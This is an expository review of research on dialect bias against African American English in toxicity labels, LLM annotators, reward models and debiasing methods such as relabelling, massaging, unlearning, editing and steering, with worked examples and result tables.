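For dialect, the closest thing to a dual-label dataset is probably the 1,351 tweets that workers in Sap and colleagues' study judged with and without information about dialect or race. That is too few to train a large classifier well, but enough for a rough test. Toxicity also has no equivalent of an exam result, so the better label can only be another judgement by someone with more knowledge or context.

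### Measures that need no correct labels

Demographic parity needs no toxicity labels. Favier and colleagues show that under label bias, a model's demographic parity gap is the same on biased and unbiased data, given enough examples. Under selection bias the gaps differ, because the biased test set contains the wrong mix of people.

Paired tests are another option. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) borrows the idea from hiring experiments in which researchers send employers identical applications under names that suggest different races, so any difference in the replies must come from the name. For toxicity, a tester can score the same message in two dialects, as Sap and colleagues did with Perspective. The tester has to be sure that both versions mean the same thing, but doesn't need to know whether either is toxic.

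Neither measure can score the contest alone. A model that flags nothing passes both, as does one that flags everything.

### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison of relabelling and debiasing would give every method the same training tweets and original labels. People who know the dialect would label a separate test set without seeing the original labels or the models' decisions.

The test labels must not come from the same source as the corrected training labels. In *False Confidence* (2026), one model's outlines on neck scans scored about 0.89 for agreement with experts, where 1 is perfect agreement, but about 0.97 against a second model's outlines. The two models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so they resembled each other more than either resembled the experts. The second model's outlines also removed so much of the ordinary variation that a smaller gap between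 age groups became statistically significant. In a toxicity test, if one language model relabelled the training tweets and also labelled the test tweets, relabelling would win partly because both sets contained the same mistakes.

Like the final test data, validation data need good labels, because engineers use a model's scores on them to choose its settings. If the original annotators labelled the validation data, the engineers will tend to pick the version that best copies those annotators.

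Relabelling by people also adds new information to the training data, and it could win for that reason alone. To separate the effect of the information from the effect of the method, the team debiasing the model should get the same number of trusted labels, which it can use to set cut-offs, weights or estimated error rates. Even a small number can be useful. *ProbLog4Fairness* reports that 184 examples whose true label is positive are enough to estimate how often annotators wrongly label one group's positive cases as negative, to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

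The test should also include what the 2021 design lacked: random flips, deletion, a combination of relabelling and debiasing, and a count of the toxic tweets each method misses in each dialect.

Detecting a smaller difference between two classifiers takes a larger test set. If they disagreed on 6% of tweets (an invented figure), it would take about 500 harmless AAE tweets to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in their false positive rates. Detecting a one-point difference, roughly relabelling's lead over the best filter in 2021, would take about 4,700.

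## Who or what can supply better labels?

Relabelling helps only if the new labels come from a better source than the original annotators. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* used GPT-3's translations and two classifiers, though it recommended relabelling by people who know the dialect. Engineers can also use a fixed rule, an algorithm that searches for mistakes, or a newer language model that labels text directly.

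### How annotators' beliefs affect their labels

*Annotators with Attitudes*, a later study by all five researchers from the 2021 comparison and Laura Vianna, examines how toxicity ratings depend on the rater. In the first of its two experiments, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts contained swearwords, five were in African American English (AAE) without swearwords, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard scale of racist attitudes.

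People's beliefs predicted their ratings most strongly for the prejudiced posts. The higher people scored on the racism scale, the less offensive (*r* = −0.51) and the less racist (*r* = −0.57) they found these posts. No belief or trait predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts. The racism scale did predict how racist people found them, but the correlation was only 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation.

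The second experiment was closer to ordinary annotation. It had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Of these posts, 270 were in AAE, some with swearwords or slurs. This time conservative raters found the AAE posts more offensive than liberal raters did, and raters who valued tradition more also found them more offensive. Conservatives were especially likely to rate AAE posts containing the n-word as racist. Annotators may therefore disagree about AAE mainly when it contains strong language, though the two experiments differed in other ways too.

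The raters' race did not significantly affect how they rated AAE, which the researchers hadn't expected. Recruiting more Black annotators may therefore not be enough to correct the labels. But race is only a rough guide to whether someone knows the dialect, and the team recommends including annotators who speak AAE or understand that its typical words aren't inherently toxic.

### Labels from members of the group

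Nobody appears to have had AAE speakers relabel a toxicity dataset and then retrained a classifier on the new labels. The closest experiment is probably the one Goyal, Rosen and colleagues ran at Google for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). They recruited one pool of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of raters who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

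The African American and control rater pools did not differ significantly in how often they called comments toxic, but they differed more on narrower questions. African American raters had 40% higher odds than control raters of calling a comment a threat, 6% higher odds of calling it an attack on someone's identity, and 6% lower odds of calling it an insult.

Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual comments. On 12.4% of comments, the two pools' average toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of those differences must be due to chance, since two groups of five people from the same pool would sometimes disagree too. Among these comments, the control pool rated 7.2% as toxic on average and the African American pool 4.5%.

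Goyal and colleagues also trained a model on each pool's labels, but the experiment can't show much about dialect because they chose comments *about* African Americans or LGBTQ people rather than comments written in AAE. The recruitment may also have made the pools more alike, because raters had to score at least 75% on a test with set answers and the company that hired them picked the highest scorers.

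Expertise on prejudice evidently doesn't guarantee knowledge of a dialect. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier finding that ordinary annotators wrongly called posts racist or sexist more often than feminist and antiracist activists did. But a classifier trained on experts' labels still flagged tweets in Black-aligned English as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English.

A team can test its annotators before relying on them. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, describe how a team at Facebook did this with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. The method separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". In its textbook form, it uses two numbers:

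sensitivity = *z*(share of toxic posts flagged) − *z*(share of harmless posts flagged)

threshold = −½ [ *z*(share of toxic posts flagged) + *z*(share of harmless posts flagged) ]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose an annotator flags 84% of toxic posts and 16% of harmless ones in white-aligned English, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 0. In AAE, the same annotator flags 93% of toxic posts and 31% of harmless ones, so sensitivity is still 2 but the threshold drops to −0.5. This annotator can tell toxic AAE from harmless AAE but flags AAE too readily, so clearer instructions might help. If sensitivity had fallen instead, the team would probably need an annotator who knows the dialect better.

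The test requires posts whose labels the team already trusts. For dialect, AAE speakers would have to supply those labels, but a few hundred posts might be enough to screen a much larger workforce.

### If toxicity has no single correct label

Some researchers object that toxicity has no correct label, so relabelling only replaces one group's opinion with another's. *Annotators with Attitudes* argues that averaging several people's judgements into one label is inadequate for this reason. Even the definition Goyal and colleagues gave their raters depends on the audience, since it covers comments "likely to make people leave a discussion".

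The objection is stronger for some labels than for others. People who find all swearing offensive hold a standard that others don't share, and no expert can prove them wrong. But an annotator who takes "I saw his ass yesterday" for an insult has misunderstood the sentence, and someone who knows the dialect can correct the label without imposing their own taste. Many cases are harder to classify. For example, community members barely agree on the reclaimed n-word.

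One option is to keep every annotator's judgement instead of a single verdict. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of marking a certain kind of tweet as toxic, independently of the others. If a majority of five decides, about 84% of those tweets get a toxic label, and a model trained on the verdicts learns to give such tweets an 84% chance of being toxic. A model trained on the individual judgements learns 70%, which represents opinion more accurately. *Annotators with Attitudes* also suggests modelling how ratings vary with individual annotators or with their identities and beliefs. A platform could then estimate how AAE speakers would judge a tweet.

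The platform still has to decide whose judgement counts. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would flag these tweets whether the model had learned 70% or 84%. If none of the annotators knew the dialect, keeping all their judgements would preserve their misunderstanding. But if the dataset records which annotators knew it, the platform can later give their judgements more weight without paying for new labels.

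### Massaging the labels until the groups match

When nobody can judge the cases again, an algorithm has to infer which labels are wrong. Bakalar and colleagues point out that without a trusted record of the truth, such methods depend on assumptions about each group's real rates. Massaging, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2009, assumes these rates are equal across groups.

Massaging trains an ordinary model on the biased labels and uses it to score everyone. It then finds the highest-scoring person with a negative label in the disadvantaged group and makes that label positive. To balance this, it finds the lowest-scoring person with a positive label in the advantaged group and makes that label negative. These people are closest to the decision boundary, so their labels seem the most doubtful. The number of swaps needed is

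(difference between the groups' positive rates) × (size of group 1) × (size of group 2) / (total number of people)

Suppose five men and five women apply for a job, and a manager accepts four of the men and two of the women. The acceptance rates are 80% and 40%, so massaging makes 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1 swap.

| Men's scores | Men's labels | Women's scores | Women's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Accept | 0.85 | Accept |
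| 0.80 | Accept | 0.75 | Accept |
| 0.70 | Accept | 0.60 | Reject, changed to accept |
| 0.55 | Accept, changed to reject | 0.40 | Reject |
| 0.30 | Reject | 0.20 | Reject |

Both groups now have three acceptances. Whether the labels are any better depends on what was wrong with them:

| The manager's mistakes | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the men really were better qualified | 0 | 2 |
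| Rejected the woman with 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected the women with 0.60 and 0.40 | 2 | 2 |
| Rejected the woman with 0.60 and accepted the man with 0.55 | 2 | 0 |

In the third row, the true rates are equal, as massaging assumes, but massaging still doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. Each swap changes one label in each group. If all the mistakes are in one group, each swap corrects at most one label there and makes a correct label wrong in the other group.

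This is a serious problem for moderation. If annotators wrongly marked AAE tweets as toxic but labelled white-aligned tweets correctly, massaging would relabel some of the AAE tweets as harmless and, to compensate, mark harmless white-aligned tweets as toxic. Calders has since co-written several of the studies in which massaging did badly.

### Algorithms that search for wrong labels

Noise-correction algorithms look for labels that seem out of place given the rest of the data. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, compared six such algorithms on nine standard datasets. They treated the original labels as correct and chose an arbitrary trait as the protected one. They then corrupted the labels in favour of people with that trait, corrected them with each algorithm, and trained a logistic regression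 model on the result.

Three of the six algorithms stood out. Ordering-based correction trains a set of models, lets them vote on each example and changes the labels that the vote contradicts most strongly. It restored more of the original labels than any other method, but the resulting model was about as unfair as one trained on the corrupted labels. Clustering-based correction groups similar examples and gives each one the label best supported across its groups. It produced the fairest models, but they were considerably less accurate. Hybrid correction offered the best compromise. It trains two different models on the examples whose labels match their cluster's majority, then changes any other label only when both models agree.

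The researchers scored the models on corrupted test labels, on the original ones, and on labels corrected by the same algorithm that had corrected the training data. The algorithms ranked much the same on the corrupted and original labels, unlike the methods in the exam-grade experiments. On the corrected labels, three of the six algorithms made their models look more accurate than they were.

Restoring labels may not bring fairness, partly because the voting models also learn from the biased labels. In the invented example of 1,000 tweets containing "his ass", annotators had marked 800 as offensive, 500 of them wrongly. Models trained on those labels would vote "offensive" every time. The algorithm would keep the 500 wrong labels and might change the 200 correct "harmless" ones.

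*Fair-OBNC* is a version of ordering-based correction that changes a label only if doing so narrows the gap between the groups. It would therefore leave the 200 correct labels unchanged but still miss the 500 wrong ones. Its developers tested it on applications for bank accounts, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They first shuffled the applicants' ages so that fraud had no connection with age, then relabelled a random 20% of honest applicants aged 50 or over as fraudsters. The results are averages over 50 random settings of each algorithm. The figures in the "before correction" column follow from the design of the test.

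| | Before correction | Ordering-based | Massaging | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels overall (%) | about 90 | 81.3 | 89.9 | 92.4 |
| Honest applicants aged 50 or over labelled as fraudsters (%) | 20 | 16.9 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Honest applicants under 50 labelled as fraudsters (%) | 0 | 19.0 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| Fraudsters labelled as honest (%) | 0 | 90.9 | 3.1 | 12.0 |

Massaging corrected about half of the older applicants' wrong labels and introduced about as many errors among younger ones, much as it had with the ten job applicants. Ordering-based correction, which had restored the most labels in the 2023 study, made these data much worse. It changed about 27% of all labels and removed the fraud label from most real fraud cases, probably because fraud was so rare. Fair-OBNC did best, but because it also added new errors, it reduced the total by only about a quarter.

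None of the algorithms could find mistakes in the other direction. When the developers relabelled 20% of the older fraudsters as honest, Fair-OBNC reduced the mislabelled share only to 19.4%. If annotators had overlooked abuse in one dialect, and abuse was as rare as fraud is here, such an algorithm would probably miss it too.

The developers also trained fraud detectors on the corrected data and set each one to flag the applicants with the top 1% of scores. With massaging, every applicant flagged was under 50, because the younger applicants it had relabelled as fraudsters got the highest scores. Fair-OBNC evened out the groups' rates, but the detectors caught slightly less fraud. A resampling method that changed no labels did about as well, so this test doesn't show that the labels had to change.

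*FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) tries to avoid learning from the disputed labels by training a model on the advantaged group alone and applying it to the disadvantaged group. Where the model predicts a positive outcome but the recorded label is negative, the algorithm changes the label to positive. An optional second stage learns from the disadvantaged group and removes undeserved positive labels from the advantaged group.

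On synthetic data with a bias rate of 20%, FairLabel had a "correct flip rate" of 86.7%, compared with 71.9% for a baseline trained on both groups. The paper defines this as a true positive rate, which would normally mean the share of biased labels that the algorithm corrected, but the abstract presents it as how often the corrections were right. FairLabel also had a higher rate of what the paper describes as incorrect flips, at 20.0% against 11.5%.

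The difference in definition changes how accurate FairLabel's corrections appear. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 500 qualified people, 100 of them wrongly labelled unqualified, and 500 unqualified people. If the two rates have their usual meanings, FairLabel would correct 87 labels and wrongly change 100, while the baseline would correct 72 and wrongly change 57. FairLabel still has the higher F1 score in the paper, 0.88 to 0.78, so these figures don't establish how often its corrections are right.

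FairLabel can also overcorrect. In the Compas data on reoffending, African American defendants got positive predictions at 0.62 times the rate of white defendants before correction and 1.16 times the rate after it.

The method has a more basic flaw when applied to dialect. A model trained only on white-aligned tweets learns what "ass" usually means in white-aligned English, so it would probably confirm the wrong label on "I saw his ass yesterday". Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by translating the tweet first.

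### Language models as annotators

A language model can read the tweet, which gives it an advantage over algorithms that only look for unusual labels. It also costs much less than a panel of people. But it may have learned the same prejudices from its training data, and it can add inconsistencies of its own.

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students had labelled the comments, about half of them as hateful. The researchers told each model to answer as an annotator with a certain identity, such as "female" or "not female", and counted how often the label changed with the identity. Switching between "female" and "not female" changed 0.86% of labels for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model. Switching between "journalist" and "not journalist" changed 31.45% of labels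 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A consistent model can still be a bad annotator. Mistral 7B changed only 0.89% of its labels when gender changed, but its agreement with the students was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best models reached about 0.8 in some categories. No model met the researchers' standard for human-like annotation, and larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. Most models gave explanations that closely resembled the students' even when they chose the wrong label, so a model's explanations are a poor way to check its labels.

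The test counts any change of label as bias, which may be too strict. People's beliefs affect their ratings, so a model that accurately imitated different annotators would also change some labels. The models are also old, and newer ones may change their labels much less.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AAE. It tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models labelled 20 short messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each written in both standard English and AAE. The AAE versions had the same content but used grammatical features such as "ain't" and the habitual "be". Eighteen of the 19 models labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, by 9.1 percentage points on average.

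So language models don't remove the bias against AAE. The study doesn't show whether they are more or less biased than crowdworkers, because it had no human ratings of the same messages. Twenty messages is also a small sample, and following a list of grammatical features may not produce AAE as people write it.

Common checks that only swap names would miss this bias. The models rated people with names associated with Black Americans as slightly more hireable than people with white-associated names, by 3.1 points. When the same kind of introduction was in AAE, the rating fell by 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid the best-known form of hiring discrimination and left other forms in place.

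Törnberg also warns that comparing a small sample of a model's labels with human ones is unlikely to reveal the problem. If a team checks 200 labels and 20 of them are on AAE texts, a nine-point bias affects about two labels. The human labels may also have the same bias, which would make the model appear right.

Native speakers have also outperformed automated systems in comparisons so far. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on hateful sentences and harmless ones that resemble them. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was worse at telling the two apart than an individual native-speaking annotator. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Roman alphabet. The systems tested were keyword filters, classifiers and guard models, so a leading general-purpose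 model might do better.

Before using a language model to relabel data, a team can run a larger version of Törnberg's test. AAE speakers would write both versions of each message, and the model would label them separately. If the model's label changed on 15% of the pairs (a hypothetical figure), about 140 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a nine-percentage-point bias.

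## Do the findings hold for large language models?

The 2021 classifier learned from tweets that people had labelled toxic or harmless. A large language model learns mostly through pretraining, which means predicting the next word in a huge collection of unlabelled text. If that text mentions nurses mainly as women, the model learns the association, but there is no wrong label to correct.

Developers use labels afterwards, when they fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then usually on preference pairs. In each pair, a person or another model has marked one of two answers as better. Many developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

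Relabelling can mean changing the target answers or ratings in the fine-tuning examples, or changing which answer in a pair counts as better. Unlabelled text can't be relabelled, but the nearest equivalent is counterfactual data augmentation, which expands the training data with copies of sentences in which the group words are swapped, such as "he" for "she".

"Bias" also covers two problems here. A language model can write biased text, or it can give biased verdicts when a platform uses it to judge people's posts. The 2021 question was only about biased verdicts, but most of the research on language models is about biased writing.

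### Data and model remedies on the same models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, tested one data remedy and several model-side remedies on the same four language models. They used StereoSet, a benchmark that pairs stereotyped sentences with ones that contradict the stereotype. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotyped option is "He doesn't speak English" and the other is "He went to college and is a teacher". The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotyped option more probable, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option to a nonsensical one.

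The data remedy was fine-tuning on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences, which the team treated as counterfactual data. The team's own method, BiasUnlearn, trains on those sentences too, but it also trains the model to make the stereotyped ones less probable. Its penalty for a stereotyped sentence is

(2/*β*) · log(1 + *r*^*β*)

where *r* is the sentence's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original one, and *β* is a setting. With *β* at 1, the pressure to lower the sentence's log-probability is 1 at the start and 0.18 once the sentence is a tenth as probable as before. The pressure fades, so training is less likely to wreck the model. Another penalty discourages changes on unrelated text. If the stereotype score for one kind of bias drops below 50, the method swaps the two sets of sentences to stop the bias from reversing.

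The table gives stereotype scores, with the change in language score in brackets.

| Remedy | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 67.7 |
| Counterfactual data | 54.3 (+3.0) | 52.6 (+3.6) | 47.6 (+1.7) | 55.2 (+4.3) |
| Model editing (BiasEdit) | 53.9 (−2.6) | 54.2 (−3.1) | 45.9 (−13.6) | 45.2 (−26.1) |
| Unlearning (BiasUnlearn) | 50.8 (−0.2) | 50.6 (−0.3) | 49.9 (−1.4) | 51.7 (−0.4) |

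StereoSet's combined score multiplies the language score by a factor that is 1 when the stereotype score is 50 and 0 when the stereotype score is 0 or 100. Some of the published totals don't match this formula. When the totals are recalculated from the published language and stereotype scores, counterfactual data and unlearning tie at 91.1 on GPT-2 large, and unlearning leads by 1.3 to 3.4 points on the other models.

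Unlearning's advantage was much clearer on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, which neither method had trained on. Its twelve scores, for gender, race and religion on each model, were all within three points of 50. With counterfactual data, nine of the twelve were more than five points away from 50, and Mistral's religion score rose from 69.5 to 71.4. So training on counterfactual data had partly taught the models StereoSet's own sentences. But unlearning also relied on data, since it needed the anti-stereotyped sentences too. Without the part of the training that uses them, GPT-2 large's language score fell to 57.7, compared with 93.0 for the full method.

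BiasEdit, the editing method in the table, comes from *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It trains small "editor" networks that calculate changes to a few of the language model's layers. The editors learn to make each stereotyped sentence and its counterpart equally probable without changing the probability of nonsensical sentences. In the team's own tests, editing Llama 3 8B lowered the gender score from 72.3 to 49.2 and the race score from 65.0 to 53.5, but the language score fell by 10 to 13 points. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%.

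Xu and colleagues also tried counterfactual data on GPT-2 medium, made the usual way, by swapping group words. This lowered the race score only from 61.6 to 61.4. Liu and colleagues had lowered it from 61.4 to 48.4 on the same model with StereoSet's sentences. The choice of counterfactual data can therefore matter as much as the choice between changing the data and changing the model.

### Bias from pretraining

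Liu and colleagues also found evidence that the bias dates from pretraining. They added the weight changes that unlearning had produced in the base version of Llama 3 8B to the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned version's stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8, slightly closer to 50 than the 48.4 that direct unlearning produced. Both versions must therefore share much of the same bias. Fine-tuning data can add bias, however, so this result doesn't confirm the team's suggestion that a model fine-tuned from an unbiased base would stay unbiased.

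In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for the stage at which language models start to handle African American English (AAE) worse. One possible cause was the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces before the model processes it, because it splits AAE into slightly more pieces per word. When Yang made nine models process text character by character instead, the accuracy gap between dialects widened in five and narrowed in four, so the problem must lie at least partly in what the models have learned.

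Yang then compared the weight updates that different texts would cause during pretraining. Two versions of the same text, one in AAE and one in standard English, produced less similar updates than two unrelated texts in standard English. Some difference is unavoidable because models are pretrained to predict the exact words, but the result still suggests that what a model learns from standard English carries over poorly to AAE.

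### Fine-tuning on debiased text

If the bias comes from text, another remedy is to fine-tune the model on better text. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) built a system that removes strongly stereotyped sentences and rewrites others to mention the less common group. About 72% of the gendered words in their data were male, and the system brought the split to within eight points of even.

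The rewriting worked best for gender. A human checker judged 77% of the system's decisions on gender to be correct, compared with 40% for simple word swapping. For religion, the figures were 46% and 6%. A sentence like "The engineer said she would review the code" still makes sense with "he", but writers seldom mention a religion unless it matters to the sentence.

Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the debiased text. As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on the unchanged text, which most earlier studies had not done. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the more careful of two rewriting methods.

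| Measure | Ideal | Original model | After unchanged text | After debiased text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for stereotyped sentences (CrowS-Pairs) | 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| Gender bias in ambiguous questions (BBQ) | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| Toxic completions (HONEST) | Low | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Male share of gendered words, stereotypically male jobs (%) | 50 | 79 | 80 | 53 |
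| Female share of gendered words, stereotypically female jobs (%) | 50 | 71 | 60 | 74 |
| Accuracy on a common-sense test, HellaSwag (%) | 100 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 54.6 |

Most of the improvement on the four standard bias benchmarks came from fine-tuning itself. The model fine-tuned on debiased text scored better than the original model on all four, but the one fine-tuned on unchanged text scored better still on three. The 2021 relabelling experiment lacked a comparable control, because it never compared its chosen label changes with random ones.

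The debiased text most clearly affected sentences about stereotypically male jobs, which became almost balanced. Sentences about stereotypically female jobs became slightly more stereotyped, probably because the system had added women to the text without adding men to female roles. In the smallest model, sentences about stereotypically male jobs became mostly female.

Görge and colleagues suggest that 18.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) may be too few to override what a model learned from far more text in pretraining. Removing stereotypes from such a small dataset doesn't remove those the model has already learned. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of cleaning the pretraining data and training a new model on it, which is much more expensive to test.

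Better counterfactual sentences may also help. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) used a larger model to add natural context to each gender-swapped sentence, then dropped the sentences about which the model being debiased was most uncertain. They report less bias than with ordinary swapping and no loss of fluency in five models. The newest of these had only about a billion parameters, and they compared the method with model-side debiasing only on BERT and GPT-2, which are much older.

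### When fixing one bias worsens another

Most of these studies measure only the bias they set out to reduce. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession bias in turn and measuring all four each time. Two of the methods remove a "bias direction" from the model's internal signals, either at one layer (logit steering) or at the last five (activation patching). The other two were BiasEdit and an instruction in the prompt to avoid stereotypes.

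The methods significantly improved StereoSet's combined score on the targeted bias in only 20.6% of cases, and significantly worsened it on another bias in 31.5% of checks. BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score most often, in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for the prompt, 42.5% for activation patching and 35% for logit steering. It was also the least predictable, and in one run it lowered the model's language score by more than 20%.

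This is likely because models don't store these ideas separately. Much English text about religion also mentions ethnicity or gender, so changing how a model represents one changes the others. But the figures for religion are imprecise because they rest on 78 test items. With that few items, a stereotype score near 50 has a standard error of almost six points, although comparing the same items before and after is more precise.

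Some of the damage may be avoidable. Chand and colleagues targeted one bias at a time, while Liu and colleagues trained on all four together and brought each score close to 50.

Data remedies have side effects as well. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), counterfactual data lowered Llama 2's gender score on CrowS-Pairs from 60.3 to 58.3 but raised its race score from 67.6 to 71.4. The paper's own method changes the training objective. It builds prompts that differ only in the group they mention, then penalises the model for predicting different next words. This lowered the gender score to 54.1 and the race score to 55.6.

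### Preference labels

Preference pairs most closely resemble the tweet labels of 2021, because both record a person's judgement, which may be wrong. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers, both in the original mainstream English and in a machine translation into AAE. Translation should not change which answer is better, but the reward models picked the better answer less often in AAE, by four percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

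In one pair, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model preferred the refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave the PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 reward models also scored mainstream English answers above African American English (AAE) ones, even when the user had written in AAE. A language model trained on such scores would learn to reply in mainstream English. The evidence is weaker for text written by people. On 2,365 such pairs, six reward models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. The translation rules may have produced unnatural AAE that scored lower for reasons other than dialect, though the human-written texts were mostly tweets and didn't answer any prompt.

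Yang's results are mixed too. Reward models scored isolated words found only in AAE higher than words found only in standard English, but they often penalised AAE in longer passages of reasoning, depending on the task and the model. Raising every score for AAE would therefore overcorrect in some cases.

Developers could relabel the pairs by having AAE speakers judge them again, but this would help only if the original judgements were wrong. Mire and colleagues suggest that the bias could also arise because the preference datasets contain very little AAE. In that case, developers need new pairs in AAE, whether or not they relabel the old ones.

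Two studies show that adding examples to preference data, without changing the existing labels, can reduce bias in a reward model, though neither deals with dialect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that favoured features such as length, jargon and vagueness. The researchers rewrote rejected answers to include the unwanted feature, kept them labelled as worse, and added these pairs to the training data. This reduced the models' excess preference for all five features tested, most of all for jargon and vagueness. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) covers reward models that change their scores when a group-related prefix comes before an answer. Training on three extra copies of each pair, with random prefixes and the original preference labels, substantially reduced this bias in a Llama 2 model.

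### Steering a model towards the user's dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports the strongest result for a model-side method on dialect. The researchers gave six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, the first part of a tweet in AAE and asked which of two continuations fitted better, one in AAE or one in standard English. Four of the six usually chose standard English, DeepSeek-R1 was close to even, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time. On the separate tweets used to test the remedies, all six chose standard English more than half the time.

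To change this, the researchers fed each model 7,000 pairs of texts in the two dialects and averaged the difference between its internal signals. This gave a "dialect direction" for every layer. They then scrambled the AAE features in some sentences and restored the original signals one layer at a time, to find the four layers that did most to restore the preference for AAE. When the model runs, the method adds the dialect direction at those layers:

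new signal = old signal + *β* × (weight of the layer) × (dialect direction)

A larger *β* steers the model more strongly. The data-side method in the comparison was light fine-tuning on text that stayed in the dialect it began in. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening.

| Model | Unchanged (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 39.3 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
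| Phi-3 14B | 32.6 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 29.5 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43.8 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

Steering roughly doubled the gain from fine-tuning. It changed the models' choices after standard English openings by less than three points, and their scores on general knowledge and mathematics by 2.5 points at most. Three native AAE speakers compared pairs of continuations without knowing which was steered. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the unsteered one 9.8% of the time. The speakers belonged to the research team, but because the test was blind, that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

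However, users don't always want a chatbot to match their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less desirable, including on trustworthiness, than one that used standard English. So for generated text, there may be no single right target for relabelling or steering.

### Language models as classifiers

The 2021 question applies again when a language model judges posts. Törnberg found that most models label AAE as toxic more often than standard English. But the studies of editing, unlearning and debiased text measure the probability a model assigns to sentences or how it completes them, and a model can stop linking nurses with women and still label "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive.

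The steering study does include one classification task, in which the six models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Between 15% and 53% of tweets got a different label in AAE than in standard English. On a separate set of test tweets, steering raised agreement between the labels for the two versions by 4 to 14 percentage points, and fine-tuning raised it by at most 5. The fine-tuning data contained no sentiment labels, though, so this isn't a test of relabelling. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct.

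*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest equivalent of the 2021 relabelling. Swabha Swayamdipta worked on both studies. Language models rated 2,019 AAE tweets and their standard English versions from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including rudeness, aggression and intelligence. They tended to rate the AAE versions higher on negative traits and lower on positive ones. The gap grew when a model rated both versions side by side, and naming the dialects widened it further.

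The team then took a model's score for the standard English version as the correct score for both versions and fine-tuned the model on those scores. Like Zhou and colleagues, they assumed that a translation should have the same label as the original. Their translations were better because people wrote them, but the scores still came from the model they were trying to correct. If the model's score for a standard English tweet was wrong, fine-tuning trained it to give the AAE version the same wrong score.

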